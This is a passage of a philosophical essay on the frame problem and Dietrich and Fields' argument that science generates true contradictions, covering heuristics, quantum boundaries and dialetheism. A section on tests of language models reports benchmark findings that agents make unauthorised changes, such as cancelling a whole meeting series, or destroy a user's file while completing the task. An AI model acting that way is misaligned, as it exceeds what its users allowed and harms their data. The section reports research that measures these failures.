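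### Beyond heuristics

Three other papers draw different conclusions about what limited agents can do. None cites Dietrich or Fields, so they are independent positions rather than replies.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that heuristics cannot explain how organisms cope with an open world. To apply a heuristic, an agent must already have a goal and a set of possible actions, and must recognise the situation as similar to earlier ones, so it has to pick out the relevant features before the heuristic can help. Any other procedure for picking them out would need a well-defined problem of its own, and so on without end. Since organisms do find what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they do so by something other than computation. They trace this ability to the way organisms continually build and maintain themselves, which gives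 them goals of their own.

The regress stops if some heuristics operate without anything selecting them. A frog that snaps at small moving objects doesn't first have to classify its situation, because evolution has built in the response. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a fixed response can't explain how animals deal with new situations. But animals often deal with them badly, and a large stock of fallible heuristics might account for both their successes and their failures. Dietrich and Fields tried to give such an account in 1995 when they proposed promiscuous search.

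In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, Lee (2022) emphasises what an agent can achieve by acting and observing the result. His main example comes from his former student Thomas Parks, who studied networks of programs that send data to one another. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it can run forever in bounded memory. Parks nevertheless found a scheduling policy that keeps memory use bounded whenever that is possible. It starts with small limits on stored data, runs the network, and raises a limit only when the network gets stuck.

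Lee concedes that Parks did not strictly solve the undecidable problem. The policy shows how to run a network in bounded memory but doesn't determine whether that is possible. An engineer who sees memory use rising still can't always tell whether it will level off, but may not need to know. The same is often true of the frame problem. In Lee's example of cruise control, a computer planning a two-hour drive in advance would have to calculate 72,000 throttle settings, one for every tenth of a second, from the car's weight and the slope of every hill. An ordinary controller measures the speed and corrects it. This works because small errors in speed do little harm before the controller corrects them. Dennett's robot could not have learned about the bomb this way, because its first mistake destroyed it.

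Melo and colleagues want to build AI systems from components that are guaranteed to halt. A separate program, the judge, could then check each output and replace any it rejected with a safe default. They stress that guaranteed halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend, but does not make the system aligned. Checking every input may also be impractical, since there are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs.

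This proposal addresses uncomputability but not missing information. In the basement freezer example, a judge that knows no more than the robot would let it flip the switch. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Part of that difficulty is the frame problem, because the judge has to know which side effects a command will have.

### Tests of language models

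In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested 13 language models on a version of the frame problem by asking them to act as city guides. Each model received ten facts, including a building about to collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom, and had to say which ones affected the route to the library. It then had to revise the route because of a closed path and a further trip to a museum. GPT-4o graded five answers from each model on a 60-point scale. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. No small open model averaged more than 28.

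Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the main weakness is in the test. Oka turned an open domain into a closed one by listing ten facts. A guide on a real street has to notice the crumbling building before judging whether it matters. The prompt also included no map, so the grader could judge whether a route sounded sensible but not whether it was correct.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested language models on planning puzzles about things like trucks and crates, with known rules for every action. Their method makes a model write out the full state of the puzzle after each action. On questions about the effects of actions in one domain, this raised GPT-4o's score from 45.5% to 91.3% and DeepSeek-v3's from 52.2% to 100%, but it lowered the scores of the smaller GPT-4o-mini in several domains. Wu and Liu relate the models' errors to the frame problem and to the difficulty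 of listing an action's indirect effects and preconditions. Because these domains are closed, such errors are failures to keep track of the state, which an ordinary program could avoid.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of similar errors. They found that the models gather the relevant information all at once when the question becomes clear, rather than keeping a running record of the world, so they don't have to update facts that nobody asks about. But when an object is removed, the models suppress it with a fragile global tag, and the researchers confirmed several kinds of error that such a tag would produce.

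Other tests measure unintended side effects when models act as agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models that each carried out 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, which the agent should have asked about before acting. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. Across all tasks, unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the records were linked as when they were not. The models received the entire starting state, so missing information about the records does not explain these failures.

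In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates of harm in programming tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can safely run twice. An agent meets the requirement by emptying the first file, destroying the user's original. Four agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of 150 such tasks on average, but only 37.0% without the specified harm. These figures do not measure how often agents cause harm in normal use, because Chen and colleagues had a model reword ordinary tasks until a weaker agent caused harm, then kept the 150 best examples.

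None of these scores can confirm or refute the claim that guarantees are impossible because every finite agent fails in some open environment. An agent that scored 100% on every test could still fail somewhere else. A poor score shows only that one agent failed at particular tasks, which another agent might complete. Tests can estimate how often an agent fails, which the impossibility claim does not cover. If an agent completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of that kind, but in an open environment nobody can guarantee that the next task will be of that kind.

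## The 2015 argument that science produces true contradictions

The 2020 argument concerns what agents cannot find out. In an earlier paper, *Science Generates Limit Paradoxes*, Dietrich and Fields (2015) base their case for true contradictions on two discoveries scientists have already made, one in psychology and one in physics. They argue that each discovery contradicts an assumption scientists needed in order to make it.

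Dietrich and Fields compare the assumption to a ladder. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote near the end of his *Tractatus* that anyone who understood his propositions would recognise them as senseless, and should throw them away like a ladder after climbing it. Dietrich and Fields are interested in ladders that break under the climber but that the climber still needs. One of their examples is measurement, which always disturbs its object a little. Beyond a certain point, scientists are therefore measuring the object and their own procedure together. They still have to measure, because they have no other way to test a theory.

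### Patterns that are not there

Apophenia is the human tendency to find meaningful patterns in meaningless information, or in information that means something else. People see faces in clouds and on the Moon. In experiments, nearly everyone who watches coloured rectangles move around a screen sees them as acting intentionally. Evolution probably favoured such mistakes because an animal loses little by mistaking a bush for a predator, while failing to recognise a real predator can kill it.

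To know that people make these mistakes, someone has to distinguish real patterns from unreal ones. Scientists do this, but they are also people looking for patterns, and they rely heavily on whether others see the same thing. Agreement is not a safe test, because people throughout history have agreed that they see a Man in the Moon. Dietrich and Fields therefore ask whether many or most of the patterns that scientists find might be unreal too. They think nobody can dismiss this doubt as armchair speculation, because it comes from laboratory evidence. Yet scientists cannot give up the distinction, because the experiments on apophenia depend on it.

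### Boundaries in a quantum world

The case from physics begins with the premise that every experiment assumes boundaries between systems. To use a voltmeter, a physicist has to tell it apart from the table it stands on, recognise it again later, and assume that the colour of the table does not affect the reading. The physicist also has to be distinct from the voltmeter.

Dietrich and Fields argue that quantum theory rules out objective boundaries. They say interaction inevitably entangles systems, and entangled systems have no separate states. Physicists can treat the entanglement as negligible, but any experiment to check this approximation requires drawing a boundary around something.

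Dietrich and Fields add that the laws of physics do not depend on how people group things. An oxygen atom obeys the same laws in someone's lungs as in the surrounding air. They call a boundary objective only if every competent observer, in any situation, would have to recognise it, and they think this could happen only if the laws themselves maintained the boundary. They used the same claim about boundaries in 2020 when they posed the quantum frame problem.

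### The Ladder Schema

Dietrich and Fields set out the structure that the two cases share in what they call the Ladder Schema. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. Let W be the set of all scientific propositions. It contains everything that scientists know or would claim to know, including data, explanations and assumptions.
2. Take one science, whose propositions are a part of W.
3. Eventually its practitioners discover a revolutionary proposition, x.
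4. Let Iₓ be the set of propositions in that science that are incompatible with x.
5. A function A takes x and Iₓ and gives K(¬Iₓ), the knowledge that every proposition in Iₓ is false.

In an ordinary revolution Iₓ is small. The geologist James Hutton argued that the Earth was immensely old. This claim, x, was incompatible with the belief that God had created the Earth a few thousand years earlier. Geologists gave up that belief and kept most of W.

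The paradox arises when x applies to everything. If x is "There are no objective boundaries", it threatens every experiment and therefore everything scientists have learned from experiments. Dietrich and Fields argue that Iₓ then expands to include all of W. But x is also in W, so it is both true, because scientists know it, and false, because everything in W is false.

In the psychological case, x starts as "Those patterns are due to apophenia", where "those" refers to patterns like the face that some people see on a hill on Mars. Dietrich and Fields find no principled way to stop "those" from referring to every pattern, including the ones in scientific theories.

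### Russell's paradox and the Inclosure Schema

Dietrich and Fields then try to show that these are limit paradoxes. A limit paradox is a contradiction in which an object falls both inside and outside a totality. Bertrand Russell found a famous one. Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of all cats, for instance, is not a cat. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member of itself. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself.

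The philosopher Graham Priest holds that many paradoxes share a structure, the Inclosure Schema. It has a totality Ω and an operation δ. Given any definable part X of Ω, the operation produces an object δ(X) with two properties:

- Transcendence: δ(X) is not in X.
- Closure: δ(X) is in Ω.

These are compatible while X is only part of Ω, because δ(X) can be in Ω but outside X. When X is all of Ω, δ(X) is both in Ω and not in Ω.

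For Russell's paradox, Ω is the set of all sets, and δ(X) is the set of all members of X that are not members of themselves. Suppose X has two members, the set of all cats and the set of all dogs. Neither is a member of itself, so δ(X) contains both and is the same set as X. This set is not one of its own two members, so δ(X) is not in X (transcendence). It is a set, so it is in Ω (closure). Closure holds for any X because δ(X) is always a set. Transcendence also holds for any X, because if δ(X) were in X, it would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. When X is Ω, δ(X) is R.

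Dietrich and Fields match the two schemas like this:

| Inclosure Schema | Russell's paradox | Ladder Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | All sets | W, all scientific propositions |
| X | Any set of sets | Iₓ, the propositions incompatible with x |
| δ(X) | The members of X that are not members of themselves | K(¬Iₓ), the knowledge that everything in Iₓ is false |

In an ordinary revolution, K(¬Iₓ) is not in Iₓ, because it is true and everything in Iₓ is false. It is in W because it is a scientific result. When Iₓ becomes all of W, K(¬Iₓ) becomes K(¬W), the knowledge that every scientific proposition is false. Dietrich and Fields argue that we have this knowledge because we know that we cannot stop x from applying to everything. K(¬W) is therefore true, and since everything in W is false, it lies outside W. But they argue that it also lies inside W, because their own paper, which establishes it,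 "is a bit of science".

The argument does not fully match Russell's paradox because the function A, unlike Russell's operation on sets of sets, does not work on every set in its domain. Russell's contradiction comes from carrying a general rule to its limit, but A is not a general rule for sets of scientific propositions. If X contains only the proposition that copper conducts electricity, A would have to produce the knowledge that copper does not conduct, which nobody has. Dietrich and Fields therefore have to show directly that x refutes all of W.

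### Does x refute everything?

Being unable to rule something out is different from knowing it is true. A cashier who learns that some banknotes in the till are forged, and cannot tell which, should not be sure that any particular note is genuine. But the cashier has not learned that all of them are forged. Similarly, evidence that people sometimes see unreal patterns may leave us unable to prove that a given pattern is real, but it does not show that every pattern is unreal.

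Research on apophenia, the tendency to see patterns that aren't there, could not show that all patterns are unreal, because its evidence consists of patterns. Sharper photographs of the "face" on Mars revealed an ordinary hill, but they count as evidence only if the shapes in them are real. Dietrich and Fields reply that exempting scientific patterns begs the question. But the pattern of eclipses differs from the Man in the Moon because it lets astronomers predict the next eclipse to within seconds. A sceptic can call successful prediction another unreal pattern, but that is the old philosophical doubt about all knowledge, which does not depend on psychology.

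The boundary case does not refute everything either. "Seven is a prime number" is compatible with a world without boundaries, and Dietrich and Fields say that quantum theory gives no reason to be sceptical about energy or electric charge. Iₓ contains only propositions incompatible with x, so it cannot include x unless x already contradicts itself. At most, x undermines the evidence for x. If quantum theory implied that nobody had ever done an experiment, physicists would lose their reason for believing it. They would then have grounds to doubt x, but not to call it both true and false.

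There is also a consistent way to treat K(¬W) even if it belongs to W. If a Cretan says that everything Cretans say is false, his statement must be false, because if it were true it would also be false. No contradiction follows as long as some Cretan has said something true. K(¬W) likewise implies that every proposition in W is false, including itself. If even one proposition in W, such as the one about copper, is true and not also false, then K(¬W) is simply false.

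### Which boundaries does an experiment need?

Dietrich and Fields concede that entanglement "presents no problem" if an objective boundary means one that typical human observers agree on, and they add that these are the only observers who count in practice. This concession removes the contradiction. Experiments require boundaries that experimenters can agree on and find again, while according to x, the laws of physics don't single out any boundary for all possible observers. Both can be true, just as navigators need an agreed line of zero longitude but don't need it to be a natural feature.

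Philosophers often avoid an apparent contradiction by distinguishing two senses of a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) warns that each distinction needs independent support, because assuming that one must always be available begs the question against people who believe in true contradictions. Dietrich and Fields provide that support here by drawing the distinction themselves. They still feel that realism and anti-realism about boundaries both appear absolute, and suggest that both may be true. But a physicist can use a voltmeter without any view about what every possible observer would recognise.

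The regress about checking boundaries is a reason for caution, but it is not a contradiction. To test whether the table affects the voltmeter, a physicist can treat the two as one system, change the table and see whether the reading changes. This test assumes a boundary around the combined system, but not the boundary being tested. Another experiment can check the new boundary, but every such experiment has to assume some boundary of its own.

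The physics also needs two corrections. First, interaction does not always entangle systems. For example, an interaction can flip a target qubit if a control qubit is in state 1 and do nothing if the control qubit is in state 0. If the control qubit is definitely in one of these states, the two qubits remain separable. They become entangled only when the control qubit is in a superposition of both states.

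Second, whether a state is entangled depends on how one divides the whole into parts. Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with pairs of qubits in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*. The state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is entangled if the parts are the two qubits. But it is separable if one part is whether the two bits are the same or different, and the other is whether the sign between the terms is plus or minus, because the first is definitely "same" and the second is definitely "plus".

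Dietrich and Fields cite similar results to support their view that no boundary is objective. The results also count against one of their versions of x, "The universe occupies an entangled quantum state", because that statement is true or false only relative to a way of dividing the universe into parts. A more defensible x is that the laws of physics do not single out any particular division, which leaves physicists free to choose a useful one.

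### Decoherence and quantum Darwinism

Some physicists think that quantum theory can explain objective facts about ordinary things without relying on human convention. When light and air molecules bounce off a dust grain, the grain becomes entangled with them, and soon nobody can detect interference between its different possible positions. This process is called decoherence, and the states of the grain that survive it are called pointer states.

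The physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism adds that the environment carries away many copies of information about these states. As *Decoherence, quantum Darwinism, and the generic emergence of our objective classical reality* (2018) explains, observers examine fragments of the grain's environment, such as some of the scattered light, instead of measuring the grain directly. Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek defined a property as objective if many observers can discover it without prior knowledge of the system and reach a consensus on it without prior agreement.

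Dietrich and Fields object that the theory assumes what they want proved, because its calculations begin by separating a system from its environment. They draw on earlier work by Fields, who argues in *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* (2011) that observers cannot reach a consensus about an apparatus unless they already share assumptions about what they are observing, but the definition forbids such shared assumptions. In *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism* (2010), Fields also argues that letting the observers handle the system first would not help, since they would still have to assume its boundary.

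The objection works against the definition as worded, but not against a weaker one. Two people must agree that they are talking about the Moon before they can agree that it is full, yet their agreement on the topic does not make the Moon full.

Kastner (2015), in *Classical selection and quantum Darwinism*, argued that the theory is circular because physicists divide the world into parts that humans can already recognise, such as atoms and instruments, and so assume the classical world they claim to derive. Kastner also complained that supporters of the theory had not answered Fields. Zurek (2015) replied directly, under the same title, that without separate systems there is no measurement problem to solve. To ask why nobody sees Schrödinger's cat both alive and dead, one must already distinguish the cat from the atomic nucleus that determines whether it lives. If stating a problem requires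 certain assumptions, Zurek argued, "surely they can be used to solve it".

This is a good defence of decoherence as an explanation of measurement, but it does not show that the boundaries are objective. Zurek granted that how to define a system is an open question that decoherence alone cannot answer, and suggested that the answer depends on interactions. For instance, a molecule is held together by the forces between its atoms, which makes it different from an arbitrary collection of atoms whether or not anyone is looking.

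Later work partly supports both sides. Adil and colleagues fixed the laws of a small simulated world of qubits and used an algorithm to search for ways to divide it so that some states resist entanglement. They found that several such divisions can coexist, and that these need not match our ordinary idea of things in different places. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) gives another example, a system that physicists can describe as a collection of either spins or particles called fermions. Dietrich and Fields are therefore right to doubt that physics determines a single correct division. But many divisions fail Adil and colleagues' test, so the choice is not wholly up to the observer.

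### A true contradiction or a false premise?

Most scientists and mathematicians who derive a contradiction reject one of the assumptions behind it. In American Scientist (2016), Noson Yanofsky illustrates this with a village that has one barber and a rule that nobody may both cut their own hair and go to the barber. If the barber cuts his own hair, he has also gone to the barber. Yanofsky concludes that no village can enforce this rule if its barber needs a haircut. Similarly, we can reject the premise that experiments need observer-independent boundaries or that x refutes all of W.

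Dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, permits a different response. Its main support comes from sentences such as "This sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. The standard objection is that in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. If it is raining, then either it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese. If it is also not raining, the Moon must be made of cheese. Dialetheists reject the last step, because it assumes that a true sentence cannot also be false.

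In arguing for transcendence, Dietrich and Fields assume that no proposition is both true and false. They infer that K(¬W) lies outside W because K(¬W) is true and everything in W is false. But if a proposition can be both, K(¬W) could be true and still belong to W.

Another objection is that a dialetheist who says "not A" has not ruled out A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Priest replies that denying a claim is a different act from asserting its negation, so a dialetheist can still disagree with someone by denying their claim. The encyclopedia also explains that dialetheists decide whether to accept each contradiction on its merits, treating consistency as one virtue of a theory alongside others such as simplicity. By that standard, "This sentence is false" is a serious candidate, because consistent solutions tend to lead to new versions of the paradox. The boundary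 paradox is a much weaker candidate, since a simple distinction removes it.

Fitting the Inclosure Schema would not by itself show that a contradiction is true. *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013) points out that the schema also fits Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers. Given any supposedly complete list, Cantor constructs a number that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. A complete list would have to include this number, but the number differs from every entry. Mathematicians conclude only that the list was incomplete. Priest excludes such cases by requiring the schema's premises to be true. Under that requirement, Dietrich and Fields must establish their premises before the schema can support their conclusion.

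Even some dialetheists distrust the schema. Priest holds that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same solution. In *End of inclosure*, Beall tests this principle with a version of Curry's paradox, the sentence "If this sentence is true, then everything is true". He argues that the paradox fits the schema as well as Russell's does, but that a dialetheist cannot accept the sentence as true, because everything would then be true. Priest and four colleagues replied that Curry's paradox in general does not fit, since similar sentences can be used to derive harmless truths as well as absurdities. Beall answers that this defence would also exclude paradoxes they want the schema to cover, such as "Either this sentence is not true or everything is true".

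### Bracketing the paradox

Dietrich and Fields do not want scientists to change how they work. Physicists already create conditions in which isolation is a good approximation, for example by trapping a particle at a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, where it hardly interacts with anything. Dietrich and Fields recommend "bracketing" the offending discovery, or using it in limited theoretical contexts and ignoring it elsewhere. They doubt that people could do otherwise. An infant feels the hard surface of a wooden block without inferring that the block has a boundary, and no adult can really imagine a world without separate things.

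Dietrich and Fields end by recommending epistemic modesty. Evolution shaped human minds for social survival in a harsh environment, so they may be unable to learn the whole truth about the universe. Dietrich and Fields would therefore give up the Enlightenment hope of a God-like understanding. This advice does not depend on the contradictions. Because people see faces in clouds, they have reason to check a striking pattern against new data. Physicists can divide the same system into either spins or fermions, which is a reason to doubt that the world has only one set of parts.
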